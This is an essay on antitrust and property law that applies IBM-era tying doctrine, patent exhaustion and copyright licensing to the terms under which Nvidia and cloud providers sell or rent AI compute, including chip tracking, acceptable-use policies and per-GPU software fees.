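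The Ninth Circuit ruled for Apple because Apple's licence did not restrict creativity or competition. Psystar could still write its own operating system, and Apple had not forbidden anyone to make rival software. The court added that copyright owners may not use licence conditions to stifle competition. The decision therefore depends on Apple's market position, since its computers competed with a much larger number of Windows machines. In *Digidyne*, Data General lost over nearly the same restriction on its operating system because its customers could not easily switch.

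### An effect test

In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court judged IBM's card requirement by its practical effect, not its wording. The same approach could serve as a test for the conditions vendors place on how their compute is used.

Whether a term is a use condition or a purchase condition depends on what the customer would have to change to comply. If it would have to stop or alter the work itself, whoever supplied its equipment, the term is a use condition. If it could carry on with the same work after replacing a rival's product with the vendor's, the term is a purchase condition, however the vendor has phrased it. IBM's term was a purchase condition because an office in 1935 could tabulate the same payroll once it replaced other makers' cards with IBM's. The Sinclair clause was one too, since a petrol dealer could pump just as much through Sinclair's pump as long as the petrol was Sinclair's,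 but it was lawful because dealers had alternatives. The test therefore determines only which body of law applies, and a plaintiff would still have to prove market power and foreclosure.

Acceptable use policies are easy to defend because a customer cannot comply with them by buying more from the vendor. The Israeli unit could not have satisfied Microsoft that way, and a spammer cannot make spam acceptable by also renting Amazon's database. The remaining risk is selective enforcement. A ban on harming "individuals or organizations" is broad enough to cover many customers, so a provider could overlook breaches by loyal customers while suspending those who also used a rival's cloud, which would make loyalty the real condition. To prove this, a plaintiff would need to compare how the provider treated customers who had broken the same rule.

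The GeForce clause is less obvious. It does affect purchases, because a company running AI models on gaming cards in a data centre can continue the same work by buying different cards. But the product it excludes is Nvidia's own. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) describes the customer's choice as buying Nvidia's more expensive cards or switching to AMD, which would give a rival the sale.

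The clause is better understood as a way to charge businesses more than gamers. In December 2017 Nvidia began selling the Titan V for $2,999. It had the same processor as the Tesla V100, a data-centre card that cost roughly three times as much, but less memory. If data centres could have used the Titan freely, many would have bought it, and Nvidia would have had to raise its price or lose revenue on the more expensive card. AT&T's division between home and cinema amplifiers also separated two groups of customers for one invention. Customers locked in to CUDA may pay a great deal more because of the clause, but that is not foreclosure, and American antitrust law generally lets a seller charge different customers different prices if competition among sellers does not suffer.

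The CUDA translation clause fails the test because it is a purchase condition written as a limit on software. A customer may run a compiled CUDA program on an Nvidia chip, but the clause bars the steps that would let the program do the same work on an AMD chip. The customer can comply by buying Nvidia's chip, without changing its work. The requirement that applications built with the toolkit be for systems with Nvidia GPUs is also a purchase condition, because it has the same effect.

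Nvidia could argue that it gives the toolkit away and earns its return on chips, so a rival that runs CUDA programs by translation benefits from work it did not pay for. That argument has some force as a justification under the rule of reason. Nvidia could also cite Psystar, which supports the general right to confine software to the maker's own machines. Psystar is weaker support than it seems, because Apple restricted its own operating system, whereas the translation clause extends to programs that customers wrote themselves and own. Finally, Nvidia could argue that customers can still rewrite their source code for another chip, so the clause makes leaving more expensive but not impossible. How much this matters depends on how many customers rely on programs whose source code they do not have. Section 3 of the Clayton Act may not apply, since it is doubtful that a free software download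 counts as a lease or sale of goods, so a plaintiff would probably need the Sherman Act.

The test misses some terms that might harm competition. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Customers could not make that work acceptable by buying something else from OpenAI, so the term is a use condition rather than a tie, but it directly protects OpenAI from rivals. A court would have to consider such a term as a possible restraint of trade without relying on tying law.

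### Cloud providers as enforcers

Some AI governance researchers want providers to restrict and monitor use more than they do now. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers are well placed to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in controlling money laundering. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, and most developers rent them from a few companies. Those companies could secure their systems against theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report about their work, and withdraw compute from anyone who breaks the law.

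They could do part of this without reading a customer's data. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a run of that size needs at least

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million chip-hours.

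A provider can establish from its billing records that a customer who rented fewer H100-hours than that cannot have crossed the threshold at that precision on its machines. At $2 an hour, the bill for that many hours would be about $56 million, which is hard to overlook. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve both the hours and the bill. A customer could also divide the work among several providers, though splitting one training run between distant sites is difficult.

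Billing records show how much a customer computes but little about why. In its second review, Microsoft could likewise measure the unit's storage but needed journalists to learn what was in it. A provider that wanted to know more would have to ask the customer. The 1956 decree barred IBM from making customers disclose how they meant to use its machines, and a similar rule for cloud companies would prevent much of what Heim and colleagues propose.

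Later work has sought ways to apply rules to chips that customers run themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside the main chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, to check that each job complies with an agreed set of rules. A cloud provider would not have to watch the customer, though someone would still have to write the rules.

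The main political objection to use conditions concerns that authority. Microsoft decided that the Israeli unit had probably broken its terms, and no court heard evidence on the question. Even if that result was right, the same power would let a provider cut off a newspaper, a clinic or a political party under a policy that it had written and could rewrite. A private company is also badly placed to judge whether a customer's conduct is lawful, especially when the customer is a government and the relevant law is the law of war. And it has a commercial reason to be lenient with its biggest customers.

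Smith replied that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what to offer its customers. American law largely supports him. Since *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), a company acting alone has been free to choose whom it deals with, unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Smith's argument is convincing when the customer can go elsewhere, as the Israeli unit reportedly planned to do, but then the refusal does little to prevent the harm. If the few largest providers all turned away the same customer, the refusal would work, but it would be much harder to describe as one company's choice about its own business.

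Heim and colleagues would answer part of this objection by having governments set the rules and providers apply them. Customers could then challenge a rule in court, and a provider that suspended a customer would have to name the law the customer had broken. The difficult cases are those in which no law covers the use or the state itself is the customer, because the provider's own terms are then the only rules available.

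## The case that selling hardware ends the seller's control over it

A cloud provider can enforce its terms because the customer's work runs on the provider's machines, whereas a company that buys accelerators takes them away. Some people hold an old view of property under which the seller's control ends with the sale. On this view, the owner may run anything on the chips, alter them and sell them to anyone, because the seller had its chance to profit when it set the price. They also argue that restrictions binding later owners burden trade, since every later buyer has to find out what the first one agreed to.

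Groups with very different aims support this view. When the printer company Lexmark tried to stop a small firm from refilling Lexmark toner cartridges, Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, sided with the refiller in the U.S. Supreme Court. So did Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, AARP, which represents older Americans, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Court ruled for the refiller in 2017 on the basis of patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorized sale ends the patent holder's patent rights over the item sold.

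### From mimeographs to toner cartridges

The rule goes back to the 1850s, but for five years the U.S. Supreme Court allowed patent owners to avoid it. In *Henry v. A. B. Dick Company* (1912), the company had sold an office copying machine, the Rotary Mimeograph, with a notice that the buyer could use it only with the company's own stencil paper, ink and other supplies. Christina Skou bought one, and Sidney Henry, who knew about the notice, sold her a can of unpatented ink. The Court held, four to three, that Henry had contributed to an infringement of the patents on the machine.

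Justice Lurton reasoned that a patent owner who could keep an invention off the market altogether could also sell it for limited uses, and that anyone who disliked the terms could decline to buy. The company sold its machines at cost or less and made its profit on supplies. Crouch (2024), a patent scholar, sees this as an early form of the subscription model.

Dissenting in Henry v. A.B. Dick (1912), Chief Justice White warned that a sewing-machine maker could now dictate where its customers bought thread, needles and oil. He was willing to assume that A.B. Dick could hold Skou, who had bought its mimeograph, to her promise to use only its supplies. But Henry, who sold her ink, had promised nothing. Because a patent can be enforced against people who never agreed to its owner's terms, a notice on a machine could now restrict every ink dealer in the country. White hoped that Congress would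 step in, and two years later it passed the Clayton Act.

The Court changed its mind in *Motion Picture Patents Company v. Universal Film Manufacturing Company* (1917). The Patents Company controlled the only mechanism that fed film through a projector successfully, and 40,000 machines used it. A plate on each machine limited the buyer to films made under another of the company's patents, and to any terms the company might set later. A New York cinema bought one of these projectors outright. In March 1915, after the film patent had expired, the cinema's new operator showed two of Universal's films, and the Patents Company sued.

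Justice Clarke wrote that the patent covered the mechanism, not the film an owner ran through it, and he declared *A. B. Dick* overruled. The power to add terms after the sale alarmed him most, because the company could ruin any cinema that depended on the projector by changing the royalty. The company had reportedly begun to charge cinemas according to their size. He thought the argument that buyers got the machine almost at cost only made matters worse, because the company's profit then came from supplies it had not patented.

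Justice Holmes and two other justices dissented. Holmes could not see why an inventor who may keep a patented teapot from the public may not also refuse it to people who won't buy his tea. He thought the inventor's hold over tea went no further than people's desire for the pot. The Chicago economists later built the single-profit argument on much the same idea. Both arguments are weak here because they leave out the effect on other tea sellers.

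Clarke did not decide how far a seller could bind a buyer by an individual contract, and his case concerned supplies rather than other limits on use. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, relied on these limits in his ruling when, from 1992, it let patent owners sue buyers who broke a clear restriction, such as a single-use limit on a medical device.

The Supreme Court applied exhaustion to computer chips in *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008). LG owned patents on ways of keeping a computer's data current and managing traffic on the wires between its parts. It licensed Intel to sell chips that used the patents, but had Intel warn customers that the licence did not cover computers combining Intel's parts with anyone else's. Quanta received the warning but combined Intel's chips with other companies' memory, and LG sued.

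Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that LG's patent rights had ended when Intel sold the chips. The chips contained everything inventive in the patents, and a computer maker had only to add standard parts. LG argued that no sale could exhaust the method claims that each patent included. Thomas replied that patent owners could then avoid exhaustion by having their lawyers word their claims as methods. LG relied on *General Talking Pictures*, the cinema amplifier case, but the manufacturer in that case had no permission to sell to cinemas, while Intel could sell to anybody. Thomas left open whether LG might have won damages for breach of contract.

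LG's warning was in effect a purchase condition, so the ruling is relevant to AI clusters. Suppose Nvidia patented a method by which its GPUs and switches share work. If the inventive part is in the GPU, and the GPU has no reasonable use outside the method, selling the GPU ends the patent rights and the buyer may complete the system with another company's switch. If the invention is the combination itself, Nvidia would have a better argument, because Thomas treated such patents differently.

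In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's view that a seller could use patent law to enforce restrictions on a product after selling it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017) explains that Lexmark sold cartridges at full price, or at a discount to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them.

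Chief Justice Roberts held that Lexmark had no patent claim once it had sold a cartridge, no matter how clear its restriction was or where in the world the sale took place. Only Justice Ginsburg disagreed, and only about foreign sales. Mann, in *Federal Circuit loses again*, quotes Roberts's example of a shop that repairs and resells used cars. The shop can do business because it only needs to know that the person bringing in a car owns it. If patent rights survived the sale, the shop would also have to worry about the maker of every patented part. Roberts also cited an estimate that a smartphone might use 250,000 patents.

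Lexmark argued that sellers need restrictions in order to charge different prices for different uses, and *Brief of 44 Law, Economics and Business Professors as Amici Curiae* (Barnett and Sichelman, 2017) supported the company. The argument has some force. If a cartridge costs $100 without restrictions or $80 with a promise not to reuse or resell it, and refillers can collect the $80 ones, Lexmark has less reason to keep offering the discount, and customers who never meant to refill anything may lose it. But the Court left Lexmark free to offer the discount and to enforce the promise against the customers who made it. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) warns that enforcement may be hard in practice, and few companies want to sue thousands of customers. A chip maker has fewer and much larger customers, so contracts should serve it better.

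### A chip sold with a no-military-use term

Suppose a chip maker sells 1,000 accelerators to a cloud company for $30 million. The contract forbids military use and requires the cloud company to impose the same ban on anyone it resells the chips to. Two years later, the cloud company resells the chips to a drone manufacturer without mentioning the ban, and the manufacturer uses them to train targeting software.

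The chip maker has no patent claim against either company. Its own sale ended its patent rights in those 1,000 chips, even if the drone manufacturer knew about the ban. The chip maker could still sue anyone who copied the chips, because exhaustion covers only the articles sold. The answer would change if the chip maker had licensed another firm to make the chips and sell them only to civilian buyers, and that firm had knowingly sold to the drone manufacturer. That sale would be unauthorized, so both the firm and the manufacturer would infringe, as in *General Talking Pictures*. The chip maker could then seek damages and an injunction.

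The chip maker has a contract claim under state law against the cloud company for failing to pass on the ban. But contract damages compensate the seller for its loss, and the chip maker received its full price and loses no sale when somebody trains targeting software. Unless the contract fixed a reasonable sum in advance, the award could be close to nothing. A court could order the cloud company not to resell more chips without the ban, but that would not affect the chips already sold. The drone manufacturer promised nothing, so the chip maker could hold it liable only by proving that the manufacturer knew of the cloud company's promise and induced the breach.

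A software licence gives the chip maker a way to act against the drone manufacturer. The chips need a driver, and the manufacturer will probably have to accept a licence when it downloads one from the chip maker. If that licence covers only non-military work, installing the driver for targeting software may infringe the copyright as well as break a contract, under the distinction in *MDY v. Blizzard*. The chip maker could then ask a federal court for an injunction and, if it had registered the copyright in time, for statutory damages for each work infringed. One driver may count as one work, so the damages would be small compared with the price of the chips. The injunction would matter more, because the chips are of little use without a driver.

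Firmware, the software stored on the hardware, is a harder question. Copyright has an exhaustion rule that lets the owner of a copy resell it. But in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that customers do not own their copies of a program if the seller grants only a licence and significantly restricts its transfer and use. On that reasoning, the cloud company could sell the chips but not the right to run their firmware. A court might well resist that result, since a seller could otherwise avoid *Lexmark* by putting a little software in everything it makes.

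If the chip maker had leased the chips, the cloud company would not have owned the chips it sold. The chip maker could end the lease, claim damages from the cloud company and, under state law, usually recover the chips from the drone manufacturer, even if the manufacturer had bought them in good faith. The main exception protects people who buy in the ordinary course of business from a lessee that deals in such goods. A patent claim against the manufacturer would probably succeed too, although Rantanen points out that *Lexmark* left open the role of patents when a transfer falls short of a sale. Even if the contract were called a lease, state commercial law would treat it as a sale on credit if it ran for the chips' whole useful life and ended with a purchase for a token sum.

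Henry's lawyers had conceded in 1911 that a maker who wanted lasting control could lease its machines. IBM only leased its tabulators until the 1956 decree required it to offer them for sale as well.

### Locks that need no lawsuit

The same lawyers argued that buyers would not take the mimeograph notice seriously, because the company could not monitor how thousands of purchasers used its machines. Sellers of computing hardware can now monitor use, at least in part, and can also build the restriction into the product.

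Lexmark put a microchip on its discounted cartridges that stopped them from working after a refill, until refillers found ways around it. In 2021, Nvidia similarly wanted cryptocurrency miners to buy a separate line of products, so it designed the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, to run at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum. The limit applied to both first and second-hand buyers, whether or not they had agreed to any terms. But within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit.

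Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this", while the industry's trade association had publicly called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". Foster's account is second-hand, but the November announcement makes it easier to believe.

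In the drone example, a location check could show that the chips had left the cloud company's data centre, but not what they were computing. The chip maker could then withhold support and updates without going to court. It could also inspect in person. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia sent field inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine.

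Patent exhaustion does not stop a seller from building a lock into its hardware, because it takes away a right to sue and does not oblige anyone to sell an unrestricted product. The owner can, however, break the lock without infringing the patent. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 may still prohibit this, since it forbids people to bypass a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work, and firmware is such a work. Courts disagree about how far the Act extends. In 2004 an appeals court lifted an injunction that Lexmark had won under the Act against a maker of substitute cartridge chips, partly because anyone who bought the printer could read its program anyway. The Ninth Circuit was more favourable to sellers in *MDY*, holding that bypassing a barrier can be unlawful even where no copyright infringement follows.

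Antitrust law applies to a technical lock only if the lock shuts out competitors. Section 3 of the Clayton Act applies only where the buyer has accepted a condition, and a buyer makes no promise when a machine is built to reject a rival's part. If IBM had designed its tabulators to jam on other companies' cards, the government would probably have had to prove monopolization under the Sherman Act.

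Courts are reluctant to judge product design, but they sometimes do. In *C. R. Bard v. M3 Systems* (1998), the Federal Circuit upheld a jury's verdict against a company that had altered its biopsy gun so that rivals' needles no longer fitted, because there was evidence that it wanted to exclude rivals rather than improve the gun. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the maker of a patient monitor that would not work with generic sensors, because it accepted that the new design was an improvement. If an Nvidia GPU did not work with other companies' switches, the outcome of an antitrust suit would depend on whether Nvidia could prove a real technical benefit. A lock against military use excludes no rival, so a plaintiff would have no antitrust claim.

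Right-to-repair advocates answer that owners should be as free to open a lock as they are to ignore a notice. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the 1998 Act every three years. For the 2024 round, the repair company iFixit and its allies requested one for commercial and industrial equipment, such as business servers, but got one only for retail food equipment, such as soft-serve ice cream machines. New York's 2022 repair law also leaves out products sold only under contracts between businesses. Phone owners therefore have clearer repair rights than the owner of a $30 million cluster.

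Large buyers have the bargaining power to refuse chips that the seller can disable, and their lenders have reason to insist that they do. CoreWeave, a cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia GPUs as security. Chips that work only with the seller's permission would be worth much less to a lender that had to seize and resell them.

Nvidia has argued against remote control of GPUs. In August 2025, after Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that GPUs should have no kill switches, because hackers would exploit them. He contrasted such switches with software tools that customers choose to use. Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, but some cloud companies must now run it.

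### Whether chip makers are turning to leases

No maker of AI accelerators appears to have switched from selling to leasing to keep control. Google and Amazon offered their own chips through their clouds from the start, and Google has recently begun placing some in other companies' data centres. Groq's chief executive said in 2024 that the start-up no longer sold hardware and would offer computing as a service, but the reasons seem to have been commercial.

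Nvidia still sells its chips, but it is adding charges that continue after the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia discusses $2,000-per-GPU annual fee for software* describes a possible fee for a program that runs AI agents. The fee would total $10,000 per chip over five years, and Nvidia already charges more than twice as much for another software package. A customer who stopped paying would lose the software but keep the GPU, so the fee would give Nvidia less control than a lease.

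Nvidia's financing offers go further. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes guarantees that help smaller cloud companies borrow for chips in return for a share of their future revenue. The first two partners, Sharon AI and Firmus, could deploy up to 210,000 GPUs between them, according to *Nvidia offers to take a cut of AI cloud revenue* (James, 2026). Like the Patents Company's charge by cinema size, revenue sharing lets the seller earn more from a busier customer. But the arrangement is optional and the cloud company agrees to it by contract, so patent exhaustion does not prevent it.

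Such a contract could also limit use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers it had approved. If that is accurate, Nvidia has some control over who uses hardware it no longer owns. A rule that kept out smugglers would be a use condition. If Nvidia instead turned away customers who also rented AMD's chips, the rule would be a purchase condition, and antitrust law could apply to it even though Nvidia had sold the hardware.

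## Where the comparison between punched cards and AI compute fails

IBM's tabulating card had no use outside a tabulating machine, and Stone relied on this when he treated a requirement to use IBM's cards as a ban on everyone else's. He relied on the fact that any competent printer could make the card when he rejected IBM's argument about its reputation. An office that stopped buying cards could record nothing new, which gave IBM a possible motive for the tie that neither court discussed. The products that vendors now attach to compute share some of these features, but none shares all three.

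### Cards beside switches, software and support

| Product | Does use consume it? | Useless without the seller's machine? | Can others make it? | Does the customer keep buying it? | Good or service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabulating cards | Punching does, tabulating does not | Yes | Easily | Every month | Good |
| Switches and network adapters | No | Only the links inside a rack | A few large firms | With each new cluster | Good |
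| Optical modules and cables | Slowly, as they fail | Usually not | Many firms | As they fail, and with each cluster | Good |
| Licensed software | No | Often | Seldom a full substitute | Yearly or hourly, depending on the licence | Disputed |
| Support contracts | They expire | Yes | Yes, with access to parts and updates | Yearly | Service |
| Cloud access | Yes, by the hour | It stands in for the machine | A few large firms and many small ones | Continuously | Service |

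Punching used up a blank card, but an office could then sort and tabulate the same deck many times without buying more cards. Stone described punched cards as permanent records that customers could use "as often as required". IBM's card sales therefore tracked how much new information a customer recorded, and only loosely how much it used the machines.

Networking equipment differs from cards mainly in when the customer buys it. An IBM lessee bought cards throughout the lease, and without the clause a rival could have won the account in any month. A company building a cluster chooses its switches once, and they last about as long as the chips, which weakens the comparison with a requirement to keep buying cards. It also makes a tie harder to detect, because the seller needs to pressure the customer only at the time of the order, and the contract doesn't need a continuing term.

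Switches are also much harder to make than punched cards. The Government Printing Office could make good cards, whereas a competitive data-centre switch needs a specialized chip and years of design work. A vendor who says that other makers' equipment may perform badly is therefore more believable than IBM was. But high development costs also make exclusion more damaging, as in Whinston's model, and a new card printer faced no comparable costs.

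Cloud access corresponds to the tabulator, not the card. A cloud provider might tie databases, storage, network services and software licences to that access.

### The card as a meter

Economists later proposed a motive that IBM did not give in court. Heavy users bought more cards, so a profit on each card would let IBM charge them more for the same machine.

Suppose IBM has two customers. A light user runs 100,000 cards a month and would pay up to $150 for the service, beyond what the cards cost to make. A heavy user runs 1,000,000 cards and would pay up to $600. If IBM charges one flat rental and lets customers buy cards at cost, the most it can earn is $600, by charging $600 and serving only the heavy user. A rental of $150 would keep both customers but bring in only $300.

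Now let IBM charge a rental *r* and a margin *m* on each thousand cards. It takes everything the two customers would pay if

*r* + 100*m* = 150 and *r* + 1,000*m* = 600,

which gives *m* = $0.50 and *r* = $100. The light user pays $100 + $50 and the heavy user pays $100 + $500, for a total of $750. IBM needs the tie to collect the margin. If another firm sold cards at cost, both customers would pay only the $100 rental, and IBM would do better to return to the flat $600.

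The example roughly matches IBM's actual figures. IBM's three billion cards a year, divided among its 3,303 commercial customers, come to about 75,000 a month each, so the light user is close to the average customer. IBM sold its cards for about a dollar a thousand, and Stone inferred that they cost much less than that to make, which is consistent with the example's 50-cent margin.

*If One Monopoly Is Good for the Firm, Are Two Always Better* (Peltzman 2019) attributes this reading of IBM's leases to Aaron Director and calls the tie an "implicit metering device". Ward Bowman, also of the Chicago school, made a similar argument in 1957 about a machine that fastened buttons to shoes, whose owner required customers to buy its staples. Director's argument holds only if customers differ. If they were all alike, IBM would do best to take its whole profit through the rental and let competition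 keep cards cheap, as the single-profit argument predicts. The argument also assumes that IBM cannot openly charge heavy users a higher rental, either because it cannot identify them in advance or because they could sublet machines from light users.

In Peltzman's own example, customers run fewer cards when cards cost more. One customer processes 1 − *p* cards an hour at a price of *p* dollars each, the other processes twice as many at any price, and cards and machines cost nothing to make. The best flat rental is 50 cents an hour, which earns IBM $1.00 an hour from the two customers. If IBM ties its cards to the machine, it charges each customer about 28 cents an hour plus 25 cents a card, and earns $1.125 an hour.

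That example is less favorable to IBM than the one with $150 and $600. Both customers were already renting at 50 cents, so the tie adds no customers, and the higher card price leads each to process a quarter fewer cards. IBM gains 12.5 cents an hour and the heavy user loses almost 22, while the light user is no better or worse off. In the first example, the light user gets a machine only because IBM charges by use.

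Economists disagree about such ties partly because of this difference. Elhauge's *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (2009) lists price discrimination between buyers who use different amounts of the tied product among the ways a tie can raise a monopolist's profit. The Hovenkamps' *Tying Arrangements and Antitrust Harm* argues that critics who say this harms consumers have misunderstood the kind of price discrimination involved. Whether IBM's tie harmed consumers would depend on how many small offices would have gone without a tabulator if IBM had charged a flat rental, which the court record does not show.

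The record also does not identify metering as IBM's motive. Stone's opinion addresses two main defences, patents and goodwill. IBM had little reason to raise metering as a third, since admitting that the clause made heavy users pay more would not have answered the charge that IBM excluded other card makers.

The surcharge on the government is the best available evidence of IBM's motive, but it is mixed. If IBM had only wanted to meter use, it would have charged a royalty on each card the government made for itself. Instead, the surcharge stayed the same however many of its own cards the government used. But it came to nearly half of an average customer's card bill, which would have roughly replaced IBM's profit on cards if IBM earned 50 cents on each dollar of sales. IBM seems to have wanted its card profit from the government whether or not it could measure use. Metering is a plausible motive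 for the ordinary leases, but exclusion may have been a second one. Peltzman himself grants that the tie shut out all significant competition in cards for IBM's machines, whereas the salt company could hardly have monopolized salt.

### Counting hours and tokens

IBM later measured use more directly. In the 1960s its rented computers carried usage meters, and a customer who ran one for more than 176 hours in a month, about one working shift a day, paid extra.

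A cloud provider can do the same with almost no effort. Its systems record how long each customer uses each chip, and a company that runs AI models for others can count the tokens going in and out. For the light and heavy users above, a provider could charge $100 a month plus 50 cents per thousand units of work and collect the same $750 without tying another product to the service.

A provider that requires customers to take its database or network service must therefore have another reason. The service and the compute may work better together, or the provider may want to keep out a rival. It may also want to sell a package to customers who value the parts differently, as in Elhauge's argument about bundles. Metering cannot explain the Microsoft licence terms that the British inquiry examined, because Azure and its rivals can both count a customer's hours, and the price differs according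 to whose machines the customer rents.

Companies that sell chips outright are closer to IBM's position, since the sale price is the same whether the chips run all day or sit idle. But tying network switches to the chips would be a poor way to measure use, because a busy cluster needs no more switches than an idle one of the same size, and a price per chip already charges larger buyers more. If Nvidia did tie networking to its chips, it was not doing so to measure how heavily customers used them. Its revenue-sharing offers are much better suited to that.

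### The nearest equivalents to cards

Nvidia's AI Enterprise, a package of software and support for companies that run AI on its chips, has the clearest published prices. Nvidia's *Pricing* lists it at $4,500 per GPU for one year, $13,500 for three and $18,000 for five. A perpetual licence with five years of support costs $22,500. Customers of the large clouds can pay $1 per GPU-hour instead. Nvidia last updated the guide containing these prices on January 30, 2026.

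The yearly licence resembles a card in that the customer has to keep buying it, but it meters use poorly. A GPU that runs for all 8,760 hours of the year costs the same to license as one that runs for ten. NVIDIA says the customer needs a licence for every GPU in a server that hosts any of the software, so an eight-GPU server costs $36,000 a year at list price even if the software uses only one GPU. The hourly price does meter use. It is cheaper than the one-year licence for a GPU that runs less than 4,500 hours a year, or 51% of the time, and than the five-year licence for one that runs less than 41% of the time.

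Nvidia can also charge customers different prices in ways that IBM perhaps could not. Universities and members of its start-up programme pay a quarter of the standard price. The subscriptions that come with certain GPUs are tied to the individual card, and customers activate them with its serial number and may not move the software to another server. These rules prevent resale between customers, which Director argued would have defeated an openly discriminatory rental.

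Nvidia's AI Enterprise software is not a tied product in IBM's sense, because customers can run models on Nvidia's chips without it, using the free drivers and CUDA toolkit. Nvidia comes closer to tying when it includes the software with its hardware. Some GPUs, such as the PCIe version of the H100, come with a five-year subscription, so a company selling similar software has to persuade customers to pay for something they already have. Before 1969, IBM's free programs put independent software companies in the same position. Nvidia's Hopper-generation DGX servers also include the software, but buyers of the newer Blackwell ones pay for it separately.

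The other term concerns support. Every subscription includes it, and a perpetual licence requires five years of it, so nobody can buy the software and hire an outside firm for all the support. Sellers of business computing often defend such terms by arguing that customers with outdated software blame the manufacturer, a form of the goodwill defence. Oracle had a stricter policy, under which owners of its hardware could get updates to the Solaris operating system only if they bought Oracle's support. When Oracle sued some maintenance firms, they replied that this policy was an unlawful tie. Courthouse News reports that the judge, relying on the *Kodak* ruling on spare parts, let the tying claim proceed without deciding whether the policy was illegal.

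Optical modules are physically the closest match to punched cards. They are small plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light for a fibre cable, and a large cluster uses many thousands of them. Many companies make them, they fit standard sockets, and they fail often enough that operators keep spares. Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, has long programmed many of its switches to reject modules it does not recognize unless the operator enters an override command. It also reserves the right to refuse support if it traces a fault to another company's part. Unlike a tabulating card, however, a module works in other makers' switches, so a module maker can still sell to other customers when one vendor restricts which modules its switches accept. Large buyers negotiate their prices privately.

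Spare parts matter more in AI than in most computing because the hardware is used so heavily. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, and about half of them came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. But the spare for a failed Nvidia GPU is another Nvidia GPU, so a tie would have no independent maker to exclude. The legal question would instead be the one that independent repair firms raised in *Kodak*.

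### Goods, services and software

IBM's machines and cards were both goods, so the case fell within Section 3 of the Clayton Act. Many AI compute deals today include a service. The Department of Justice's *Section 2 Report* (2008), which the department withdrew the following year, notes that Section 3 does not apply to services, and the courts have enforced this limit strictly.

In *Maxon Hyundai Mazda v. Carfax, Inc.* (2014), more than 450 car dealers sued Carfax, which sells reports on the history of used cars, alleging that it had shut out cheaper competitors through exclusive contracts. Judge Nathan dismissed their Section 3 claim for two independent reasons. First, courts look at the "dominant nature" of a product that mixes goods and services, and Carfax sold information, which it delivered as electronic files. Printing a report did not make it a good. Second, Section 3 requires a sale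 or lease, and Carfax had made its exclusive contracts with car manufacturers and advertising websites, which did not buy the reports. For the second reason, a chip maker that paid a software company to recommend its chips, without selling it any, would also fall outside Section 3.

The dealers had compared the reports to electricity, which an appeals court had held to be a commodity. Nathan replied that suppliers store electricity in the form in which customers receive it, while Carfax's storage of data on a server was incidental to its service. People often describe compute as a utility, so a cloud customer might make the same comparison. It would probably fail too, because nobody can store an hour of a GPU's work, and the customer receives the results of its calculations, not a quantity of compute.

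Whether Section 3 covers software is less settled. In *Tele Atlas N.V. v. NAVTEQ Corp.*, a dispute between digital map makers, Judge Whyte (2005) dismissed a Section 3 tying claim because the alleged tying product was a patent licence, not a tangible good. He distinguished an earlier case against Novell, which supplied its software on disks and described it in its contracts as "tangible personal property". The judge in that case had left it to a trial to decide whether the goods or the intangible rights predominated. The Novell case concerned a price discrimination statute that also uses the word "commodities".

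In *Digidyne*, by contrast, Chief Judge Browning held that Data General's tie violated both Section 3 and the Sherman Act. The tied product was hardware, but the condition was attached to a software licence, so the court evidently did not think the licence put the case beyond Section 3. Whyte's reasoning would probably put a downloaded program outside Section 3, because it comes with no disk.

Under these rulings, one vendor's terms can fall under two different statutes. A plaintiff can use Section 3 against a condition that ties GPUs to switches or cables, because both products are goods. If the vendor instead requires GPU buyers to take its support contract, the tied product is a service and the plaintiff needs the Sherman Act. So does a customer who complains of a tie between rented chips and a cloud database. The Sherman Act clearly covers services. In *MDC Data Centers, Inc. v. International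 Bus. Mach. Corp.*, a 1972 suit against IBM, the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania stated that section 1 of the Act forbids unreasonable ties of both goods and services, although IBM won because the plaintiff had not shown a tie.

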